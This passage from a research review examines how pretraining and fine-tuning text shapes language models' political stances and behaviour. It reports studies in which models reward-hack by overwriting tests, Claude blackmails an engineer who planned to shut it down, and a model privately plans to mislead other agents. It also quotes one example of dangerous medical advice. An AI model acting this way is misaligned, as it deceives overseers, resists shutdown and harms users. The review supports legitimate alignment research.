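The labels also mix description with prescription. The instructions had the classifier consider the positions a document supports, its vocabulary, and which aspects of an issue it covers or omits. A report on melting glaciers that makes no recommendations could therefore count as left-leaning because of its subject. The instructions defined left and right by the views of the two main US parties, which fit British or Indian politics less well.

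### Comparing the text with the answers

To compare the documents with the models, Ceron and colleagues needed positions on particular issues. They had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as expanded environmental protection and restrictive migration policy. These instructions came closer to isolating prescriptions, since the model was to report support or opposition only when a text stated or strongly implied it. If $s$ documents support a policy and $o$ oppose it, the stance of the training text is

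$$S=\frac{s-o}{s+o}.$$

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported environmental protection and 217 opposed it, so $S=0.59$. For restrictive migration policy, 234 documents were in support and 280 were opposed, so $S=-0.09$. The classifier's labels were right 78% of the time on average, and it found 84% of the true cases. Even the two people who labelled the test documents agreed only moderately on some issues, such as restrictive financial policy (kappa of 0.48), though they agreed closely on the environment (0.89).

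The models responded to 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. Each statement came in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a reversal of its meaning. The researchers combined these with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement (6 × 12 × 30). The negations and reversals help cancel out a model's tendency to agree with everything. Scores range from −1 for a model that always opposes a policy to 1 for one that always supports it, and a model that supports and opposes it about equally often scores near 0.

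The correlation between the stances in the text and those in the models' answers averaged 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, five of which involve OLMo 3 at different stages of training. For the OLMo 3 base model, the correlation was 0.92 with Dolma 3 and 0.91 with Dolmino 3. After instruction tuning, it was 0.96 with the instruction data. For Falcon2 and RefinedWeb, it was 0.88.

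Pythia does not fit the pattern. Its correlation with the Pile was 0.66, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Pythia's answers slightly favored restrictive migration policy, while the Pile's documents leaned slightly against it. The researchers attribute the weak result to Pythia's many invalid answers. Pythia had no clear stance on four of the eight issues, while the other two base models had no clear stance on two.

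Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per policy. The usual approximation converts $r$ to $z=\operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For $r=0.88$ and $n=8$, this gives

$$z=1.38\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{5}}=1.38\pm0.88,$$

and converting back gives a range for $r$ of 0.46 to 0.98. Even this assumes that the eight policies are independent, but views on welfare and the environment, for instance, tend to go together.

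A model can also get a high correlation without reflecting how strongly its training text leans on each issue. A model that always took the left-leaning side would score 1 on the four policies that the left supports and −1 on the four that it opposes. Going by the published document counts, its correlation with RefinedWeb would be 0.91, slightly above Falcon2's. This model would also exaggerate every majority in the text to unanimity, but correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the stances. So the correlation of 0.88 doesn't show whether models copy the leanings in their text or exaggerate them.

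It also doesn't link a model to its own training text in particular. The four pretraining sets express very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model that matches one will usually match the others. Choosing models with separate training texts did help show that the leftward skew isn't specific to one dataset.

Ceron and colleagues note that their correlations do not establish cause. A base model's opinions almost certainly come from its training text, since it has no other source, but it is unclear which feature of the text matters. The model's stance might depend on the number of documents that support a policy, the facts that neutral documents report, or the kinds of publication in which each view appears. To find out, researchers have to alter the text and test whether the model's stance changes.

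### Experiments that change the text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pretraining of two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size. Three collections came from news sites and three from the discussion site Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. The researchers placed the models on the Political Compass, whose two axes run from −10 to 10, before and after this training.

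Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, from the conservative side to the liberal one, but most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. Röttger and colleagues' doubts about the Political Compass apply here too, although a constant tendency to agree with the test's statements would affect the scores both before and after training. A harder problem is that left-leaning and right-leaning sources cover different subjects, so the experiment changed the topics along with the stances.

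Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, addressed that problem with an experiment on Chinese news. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2, which had seen relatively little Chinese, to produce versions each trained on one of three collections: news articles scripted by the Chinese government, other articles from state-controlled media matched to the scripted ones by topic and date, or a random sample of Chinese web text. All versions then received the same kind of English-language assistant training.

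The researchers asked each version about China's leaders and institutions and compared its answers with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the assistant training. In Chinese, the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favorable to the government nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two collections shifted answers in the same direction, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news described the country as a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered no and referred to China's "people's democracy".

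The gap between scripted and unscripted news is the best evidence here that a text's slant matters, not only its language or subject. The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favorable, not by how much, so it could reflect many small changes. Llama 2's limited knowledge of Chinese probably also made it easier to influence. The same 6,400 articles might have far less effect on a model already trained on billions of words of Chinese.

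Both experiments added text to a model that had already been trained. To test directly whether models copy the balance of opinion in their training text or exaggerate it, researchers could pretrain several models from scratch, each on text that supports a policy 50%, 60% or 70% of the time, and compare their answers. Waight and colleagues explain that training many models this way is too expensive.

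Some researchers have pretrained models from scratch on old text alone, which changes the moral content far more. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters pretrained only on text published before 1930. The researchers had Talkie complete sentences with a verdict and a reason. One completion described hitting a child who misbehaves as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". Another described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". The researchers generated many completions, kept those that made sense, and prioritized the most common verdict, so these examples show Talkie's usual answer but not how often its answers differed.

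Similarly, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish print from before 1918. Given a period headline about "the Jewish question in Galicia", a small model continued with the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model, given a neutral opening from a news report, wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, and the first prompt invited the prejudice, so they show that the models learned it but not that they express it by default.

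Models trained on old text can't isolate the effect of stance, because old text also differs from modern text in its facts, vocabulary and genres. They do show that a language model has no built-in tendency towards present-day moral views. Later training can partly hide the effect of the old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, warn that the usual instruction data, written by modern people or models, reintroduces modern patterns. For their own model's instruction data, they used only answers built from the words of documents published before 1914.

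### Whose text it is

A model like Talkie extends a written record that is partial and unevenly preserved, as Yakura and colleagues point out, so its verdicts can't be taken as the opinions of people in 1930. The model built by Luo and colleagues is an extreme case, because 97.7% of its pretraining text comes from one collection of digitised books from Harvard's library. Its "common view" is the view of writers whose books were published and then kept by a university.

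One organisation can fill thousands of web pages, so web text doesn't represent everyone's views equally. In a large open collection of Chinese web text, Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with state-coordinated news. That is only 1.64% of the collection, but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in the collection. A model trained on this text would learn what people most often publish and copy, even if few of them believe it.

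State media can be even more prominent in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media account for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. The dataset counts independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, so a high share does not always mean government control.

Since each language has its own mix of sources, a model may answer differently depending on the language of the question. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave their most left-libertarian answers in English. Their answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian were often more centrist or right-leaning, depending on the model. In a study by Waight and colleagues, nine people compared commercial models' answers to questions about China without knowing which language the model had used. They judged the Chinese answer more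 favorable to the government in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries where one language dominates, models also wrote more favorably about the government in the local language if the country had little press freedom.

This helps explain why Durmus and colleagues found that translating a question did not bring a model's answers much closer to those of the language's speakers. Asking in another language gives more weight to text written in that language, which may differ from its speakers' opinions as much as censored newspapers do. This explanation is uncertain because other things also vary with language. According to *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a developer's home region affects the choice of training text, the languages the model supports and the moderation rules, and outsiders can't easily separate these influences.

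These counts classify documents rather than authors, so none of them shows how much of the web women, older people or poor people wrote. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that some models resemble some social groups, but the counts can't settle whether that resemblance comes from who wrote the training text.

### Obligation in edited and informal writing

Pretraining text also overrepresents books, news and reference works, which are usually edited and express obligation differently from private messages or arguments between friends. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in models' writing. They counted seven deontic modals (expressions of obligation such as "must", "should" and "have to") in texts by people and by models.

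| Kind of text | Models (per 10,000 words) | People (per 10,000 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Narratives from news articles | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| Answers to questions | 21.8 | 29.2 |
| Short fiction | 7.6 | 25.7 |
| School essays | 25.3 | 52.9 |

In the fiction and essay comparisons, GPT-4o and the people wrote to the same prompts, so the topic can't explain the gap. Claude's stories for the same prompts contained 9.7 of these expressions per 10,000 words. In a separate collection of personal advice and moral judgements, eleven models used between 13.0 and 33.5, while the people used about 50. These differences are between averages and don't appear in every text. The human story had the higher rate in only 55% of the fiction pairs, and many stories contained none of the expressions.

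The gap also depends on the expression. In the news narratives and the answers to questions, people used "have to" 5.3 times per 10,000 words and the models 1.7 times, while people used "should" 6.1 times and the models 4.6 times. The models used "must" and "need to" slightly more than people did, but in the school essays GPT-4o used "need to" 0.3 times and the students 7.7 times.

Hart and colleagues argue that models have learned the habits of formal, edited prose. Their evidence is that the models' rates fall within the range for books published over the past century, while people writing informally often exceed it. This explains why the gap is so wide in amateur fiction and school essays. It explains less well why models also have lower rates than the news narratives, which come from the *New York Times* and were edited too.

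Assistant training is another possible cause, because raters may prefer answers that sound less bossy. The researchers say they can't separate the two causes. All the models they compared in detail were assistants, and the eleven advice models probably share much of their pretraining text. If the base models used "should" and "have to" as rarely as the assistants do, the pretraining text would be the more likely cause.

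These counts show that models phrase obligations differently, and possibly less forcefully, than people who write informally, but not that models care less about obligations or approve of different conduct. A sentence can tell someone what to do without using any of the seven expressions, as in "Apologise to her", or use one without prescribing anything, as in "I had to leave early". "Should" can also express an expectation, as in "the train should be here by now", or report somebody else's rule. Two texts could contain "should" equally often even if one supports open borders and the other opposes them. Measuring which conduct a text favors requires judging what its sentences support, which the stance classifiers are designed to do, though they make the errors described above.

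## Whether descriptions of conduct in training text become conduct

Besides opinions on immigration or welfare, pretraining text contains many accounts of AI systems. Novelists write about computers that turn on their crews, researchers about models that cheat on tests, and journalists about chatbots that flatter their users. Few of these writers think AI systems should behave this way. But models' political answers tend to lean the same way as their pretraining text, and their conduct might likewise come to resemble these accounts.

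Next-token prediction gives a reason to expect descriptions of conduct in training text to become conduct. Developers get an assistant from a base model by having it continue a text in which an AI assistant speaks. If the AI systems in its training text usually lie to avoid being shut down, a lie is a probable continuation when the assistant faces shutdown. The user receives this prediction of what such a system would say as the assistant's reply, and so is lied to.

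### Out-of-context learning

In out-of-context learning, statements a model read in training change its behaviour on prompts that don't contain them. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Berglund and colleagues first observed this in 2023. They trained a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German.

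Descriptions can also speed up later training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained a model on statements about how several named chatbots behave, including one called Axolotl that favors words beginning with a vowel. The study then trained the model in rounds on answers in Axolotl's style. After four rounds, half of the model's words began with a vowel. A model not trained on the descriptions took seven rounds to reach the same share.

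Sometimes a description has no visible effect on a model's conduct until the model is trained further. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about invented characters with two habits each. Ducky, for example, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After this training, neither model discouraged friendships. When the researchers then trained them on 1,000 examples of duck-like explanations, the models also began urging users to let their friendships fade. Across three characters and both models, the habit described only in the documents appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. Models trained on the examples without the documents did not develop it. When the examples instead showed a similar habit, such as explaining science like a teacher, it appeared in at most 10% of answers.

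The documents seem to give the model a character it can play, and a prompt or further training then selects that character. "AI assistant" is also such a character, and assistant training selects it every time.

Descriptions of other people can also change a model's conduct. For *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on machine-written reports about the users of AI assistants. Four sets of reports covered the same 1,625 situations, but each set gave users a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, legitimate self-interest or simply finishing the task. In one set, for instance, researchers used AI literature reviews to share findings with the public, while in another they used the reviews to mislead funders.

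The models then played a trust game. A player starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return some of it. After seeing a record of the other player returning very little, the model trained on documents about exploitative users sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. It also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the other models did so for at most 2%. Its beliefs about users still changed when the researchers regenerated the documents without the assistants' behavior.

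Distrust is a reasonable response to the belief that people are exploitative, so the model could have produced these results without imitating anyone. Another experiment is harder to explain by distrust alone. The researchers put the same model into groups with four agents that shared a resource sustainably without it. In the first month of every run, the model privately planned to mislead the others, and all 15 groups exhausted the resource. The model may have adopted the conduct of the users it had read about.

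### Documents about reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task while defeating its purpose, for example by overwriting the tests that a program is supposed to pass. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about reward hacking makes it start doing it, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025). They used synthetic document training, which is continued training on machine-written articles, stories or reports made to convey chosen claims. One set of documents portrayed Anthropic's model Claude as a frequent reward hacker, and the other as never hacking. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Both sets used the relevant vocabulary about equally often, so exposure to the topic alone can't explain a difference between the resulting models.

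The researchers then gave the models tasks that invited cheating. One was to write a highly persuasive review of a phone from its specifications, and another model judged whether the review exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported faults. The largest model hacked on 4.7% of tasks before the extra training, 9.1% after training on documents describing Claude as a model that hacks, and 3.5% after training on documents describing it as one that never does. For Claude Haiku, which was tested separately, the figures were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. But in one smaller model the documents about a hacking Claude did not raise the rate, and in another, which often strayed from the task anyway, the documents about an honest Claude did not lower it.

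The documents also changed how the models reasoned. The largest model wrote about maximising its reward in 0.5% of its private notes at first. This rose to 7.3% after training on documents about a Claude that hacks, and to 2.2% after training on documents about an honest Claude. The honest-Claude documents were meant to discourage hacking, but Hu and colleagues think they raised the figure because some of them argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

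Little of the effect remained after realistic assistant training. The researchers gave the Haiku versions either instruction tuning or reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. Attempts to overwrite tests were already rare (0.09% of coding tasks after the documents about a hacking Claude), and they fell to about zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, apart from a small rise in deceptive reasoning in one version. Ordinary reward hacking stayed slightly higher in every version, though some of these differences may be due to chance. The benefit of the documents about an honest Claude persisted after reinforcement learning but not after instruction tuning. Developers normally use both methods in sequence, which Hu and colleagues expect would weaken the effects further.

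Another experiment suggests that weak effects can return, as they did with Ducky. The researchers instruction-tuned models until they showed very little reward-seeking, then put them in a simple environment that rewarded hacking. All of the models hacked more, but those that had earlier been trained on text about a hacking Claude showed substantially more reward-seeking than the others.

These experiments were preliminary and used an unusually large amount of text on a single subject. The models were trained on three passes through 92 to 150 million tokens about reward hacking. Ordinary pretraining text mentions reward hacking far less often and contains many conflicting accounts of it.

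### Pretraining on good and bad AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the same idea from the start of training. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model received ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other nonhuman intelligent beings. The remaining two received ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

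The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or to its own. The bad option always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The researchers wrote documents for the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503, which came from textbook chapters.

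| Training text | Bad choices, topics in the documents | Bad choices, held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

These figures are for base models prompted as an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues designed the questions to measure a model's predictions of how such an assistant will behave. The results show directly that descriptions changed these predictions, but they are less direct evidence of what a model would do with real tools and consequences.

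The good examples had by far the largest effect. The bad examples raised the rate by only six points, to 51%, on the topics they covered and had no effect on the held-out ones. The researchers averaged over both orders of the two options, so a model that ignored the options' content would score 50%. The model that read millions of documents about misbehaving AI systems therefore had no overall preference, whereas the model that read about well-behaved systems clearly preferred the good option.

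If models simply copied the conduct described most often in their training text, equal amounts of good and bad examples might have more similar effects. Ordinary text may already contain so many examples of AI behaving badly that adding more makes little difference. Or the good examples may have agreed with the rest of the training text about honesty and harm, while the bad ones conflicted with it. The fall from 45% to 31% after filtering suggests that ordinary writing about AI leads models to make worse choices. But the filter also removed neutral and favorable writing about AI, so we can't tell which kind was responsible.

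All four models then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model pretrained on bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct is easier to train out of a model that has learned to recognise it. When they added documents only near the end of pretraining, bad examples did leave a lasting increase in bad choices. The amount of bad conduct in the text therefore predicts the assistant's conduct poorly unless one also knows when the model was trained on it and what training followed.

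OpenAI found even weaker effects when it tried the same documents on a model the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compares three versions of the model, trained on documents in which AI systems behave well, documents in which they behave badly, or neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions written by Tice and colleagues, the versions still scored in the expected order, though closer together. On most tests of open conversation, the versions trained on good and bad behavior did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests where the model acted as an agent, all three had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have mattered more than how the AI systems in them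 behaved.

### Adding the reasons

The documents by Tice and colleagues described an AI's conduct and explained why it had rejected the alternative. An explanation of why an AI refused to deceive its developers is also an argument against deceiving them, so the drop from 45% to 9% can't be attributed to description alone.

Examples of good conduct may change a model's behaviour much more when they include the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where it might, for example, blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced similar temptations and resisted them. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to value honesty and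 follow established rules, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses the assistant again resisted every temptation, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

Good conduct appeared in both sets of transcripts, so the demonstrations alone can't explain the improvement. The added reasoning is the most likely cause, but the instructions also required the assistant to be open and to leave final decisions to humans, which may have improved its responses in other ways.

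Kutasov and colleagues got similar results with conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as a far larger set of transcripts resembling the test. They also used stories about AI systems that behave well, together with synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. A large collection of these stories and documents reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

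The researchers explain the original misbehaviour much as Tice and colleagues would. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so when Claude met an unfamiliar situation that resembled a dramatic story, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI systems in such stories. One piece of evidence is that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name. Even after training on the constitution, the model gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Whether a description of "systems like you" affects a model may therefore depend on whether the prompt leads the model to play the character described.

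### Does, should and should not

Kutasov and colleagues used some documents that described Claude ("Empirically, Claude tends to be like X") and others that prescribed what it should be like ("Anthropic wants Claude to be like X"). But that experiment was meant to compare documents with conversations, and the researchers drew no conclusion about which framing worked better. Elsewhere, they found that the model learned the constitution best from documents that discussed it in an open-ended way. They suspect that these documents let the model explore the constitution's details "rather than treating it as a prescriptive document".

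*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tested documents that described institutions getting better results when they considered animal welfare, and that claimed helpful and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for other species. The documents contained no moral instructions, such as a statement that anyone "should care about animals". A small Llama model trained on them scored 77% on 26 questions about the treatment of animals, compared with 40% for one trained on compassionate answers.

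The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers did, so the comparison is weak evidence about which format is better. The same Gemini model wrote the documents and graded the results, and it may have favored its own style. The result suggests that a text can change a model's moral answers without stating a moral rule. But describing a practice as successful is close to recommending it, so these documents were not purely descriptive.

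Training text that warns against a behavior can still teach it to a model. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on insecure computer code that was either presented as correct or marked with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". When asked for programs that could contain similar flaws, the model trained on code presented as correct wrote insecure code 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the model trained on code with warnings and 16.7% for the model without this training. Training on written explanations of the flaws, without any code, raised the rate to 33.3%.

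Enkhbayar concludes that the warnings gave essentially no protection, because the model learned what follows a warning but not why the warning is there. This explanation fits especially well with the fact that every answer from the model trained on warnings repeated the warning. The model had learned to write a warning followed by bad code, as in its training text. It had not simply learned to recommend the code, since anyone reading the answer would see the warning.

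However, the experiment is small. All the rates are multiples of 1/30, which would be consistent with about 30 answers per condition. The difference between 33.3% and 16.7% would then be five answers. The experiment also involves code that the model can copy word for word, so the result may not apply to a story in which somebody lies and others condemn the lie.

A disapproving label can help if it ties the bad conduct to a particular setting. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a marker word and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems behave badly only when the marker is present. In one document, an AI tells a person with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen. A researcher adds in a note that the AI would normally recommend emergency care.

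The researchers then trained the model on harmful advice with the marker in the prompt and tested it without the marker. It gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same harmful training but had not been trained on the documents. On broader tests of misconduct, the rates were 17% and 41%. The documents had taught the model to treat the bad advice as belonging to a special situation, but only partly, because prompts resembling those from the harmful training brought back more of the bad conduct. The method also did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Telling the model during the harmful training that it was an assistant that gives dangerous advice worked at least as well.

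The wording of a value may also affect whether a model acts on it. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trained three models on descriptions of human values. Training on conformity changed the models' answers to a values survey but did not have the intended effect on their verdicts about everyday conflicts. Almost three quarters of the descriptions of conformity were about holding back from something, while descriptions of values such as openness were mostly about doing something. This could mean that models learn less from descriptions of restraint than from descriptions of action, but conformity is largely about restraint, so the effect of the wording is hard to separate from the effect of the value itself.

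None of these experiments separates the effect of saying that AI systems do something from the effect of saying that they should or should not do it. To test this, researchers could choose a harmless habit, such as ending answers with a question, and write four matched sets of training documents that vary whether AI systems have the habit and whether the writers approve of it. If models copy reported conduct, the habit should become more common whenever the documents report it, even with disapproval. If models follow prescriptions, it should become more common whenever the writers approve, even if no AI system in the documents has it.

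### What later training leaves

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents encouraged. The effects of training documents last less well when later training concerns something else. In OpenAI's experiment, most of the difference between the effects of good and bad examples disappeared. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the advantage of their animal-welfare documents was gone after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction data.

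Later training that points the other way can be stronger still, but when later training fits two principles equally well, the documents a model has read can determine which one it learns. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some models read about clerks who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and others about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. All of them then trained on 8,192 decisions in which both principles led to the same crew. When the principles later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about saving money.

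Replacing 164 of the decisions (2%) with ones that favored the opposite principle undid most of this. After the replacement, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 13% of the time, and the model trained on documents about saving money chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The documents came to 190 million tokens, so a few direct demonstrations can outweigh a great deal of description.

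Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that later training leaves out. They trained models on decisions that required five of the charter's seven clauses, then tested them on the other two. Documents about the whole charter raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. When the documents described the two clauses but gave no worked examples of clerks applying them, compliance still rose, but by less.

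These experiments used an invented setting and mostly one training run per condition, and companies may have better methods than the published ones. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes a more successful attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. Training on documents about Gemini's good traits improved results on most of the safety tests, and training on example conversations improved results on all of them. But the researchers spent weeks without success, and their early models could list the traits before reliably showing them in conversation.

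In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, though that paper sounds more hopeful. In it, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios resembling their test improved the test score without improving separate audits. They argue that training on reasons and varied documents generalises better, which they showed for blackmail, sabotage and a range of automated audits, but they don't claim that this is enough to align a model. Given the stress tests, it is generally safer to expect poor generalisation, as Lindsey does, at least where later training does not reinforce what the documents teach.

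They also show that asking a model about its values can miss such a failure. In conversation, the charter-trained model knew and endorsed the charter about as much after the 164 contrary examples as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

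## What instruction tuning and preference training change

Base models often produce one-sided text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with "Medicare for All would", and it continued "be a disaster for the American people". It completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The assistant that Meta made from this base model described the healthcare plan neutrally and called abortion access a complex and sensitive topic with arguments for and against. It also hedged about cooking, calling the best way to cook a steak "a matter of personal preference".

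Meta trained its model with several rounds of instruction tuning, DPO and a step that keeps only the best of several generated answers. Comparing the first and last versions therefore can't confirm the common view that human feedback gives assistants their values. To find out which stage sets a default judgement, researchers have to question the model between stages, or change one stage and keep the others the same.

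### Stances during instruction tuning

Bhatia and colleagues followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through instruction tuning and preference training. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries. At regular intervals they saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, and had it answer each question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

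Let $v_t(s)$ be the average probability of stance $s$ on a topic at checkpoint $t$. The drift magnitude between an earlier checkpoint $t$ and a later one $t'$ is

$$M_s(t,t')=v_{t'}(s)-v_t(s).$$

A drift magnitude of 0.38 for neutrality means the share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points. Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before a stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest level. A short drift time means the change came early.

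On immigration, instruction tuning on the WildChat dataset raised the smaller Llama's neutrality by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, out of roughly 6,000, so this is about the earliest change they could have detected. Tuning the same base model on the Alpaca dataset instead hardly changed neutrality (0.01) but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

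The models moved towards the stances in their training examples. Of the WildChat examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the similar Alpaca examples were supportive. Support also rose on other topics after training on Alpaca, so the model may have learned to be agreeable in general rather than to favor immigration.

Other models had written the answers in both datasets. WildChat consists of real users' conversations with a chatbot, which Bhatia and colleagues identify as GPT-3.5. In a sample of its neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model whose survey answers Santurkar and colleagues had found very one-sided. Neither dataset was meant to teach views on immigration, but models trained on them still learned the tendencies of the models that had written the answers.

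### Preference pairs that share a stance

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual form of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, and simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which resembles DPO but drops the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They conclude that preference training on these datasets causes "minimal to no value drift".

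The paper's own figures for UltraFeedback are less uniform. Support for action on climate change rose by 0.01 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. On immigration, the increases were 0.02, 0.11 and 0.18. SimPO's effect on climate answers was larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration answers, and the paper treats Alpaca's effect as a real change of values. "Smaller than the largest effects of instruction tuning" would be a fairer summary than "minimal".

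Almost all of SimPO's shift on climate change came from a 0.24 drop in neutral answers. UltraFeedback scores answers partly for helpfulness, and refusals are rarely helpful. Training may therefore have made the model more supportive by discouraging refusals, even if the data didn't favor climate action. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

Bhatia and colleagues explain the generally small changes by a low "value gap": the preferred and rejected answers in a pair mostly take similar stances. The formula for DPO makes it clear why this matters. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training reduces

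$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Preference training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If both answers support climate action and the preferred one is merely clearer, the model learns to write clearly, while the effects on its support for climate action roughly cancel. In most pairs from both datasets, the two answers differed little in stance and more in length, tone or style.

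To test this explanation, the researchers widened the gap. They had a larger Qwen model answer each of 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. They labelled the supporting answers as preferred in one set of runs and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. The table gives the changes for the smaller Llama after tuning on WildChat.

| Topic and method | Change in support when support is preferred | Change in opposition when opposition is preferred |
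|---|---|---|
| Abortion, PPO | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Abortion, DPO | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion, SimPO | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Immigration, DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Climate action, PPO | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Climate action, DPO | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Climate action, SimPO | +0.24 | +0.02 |

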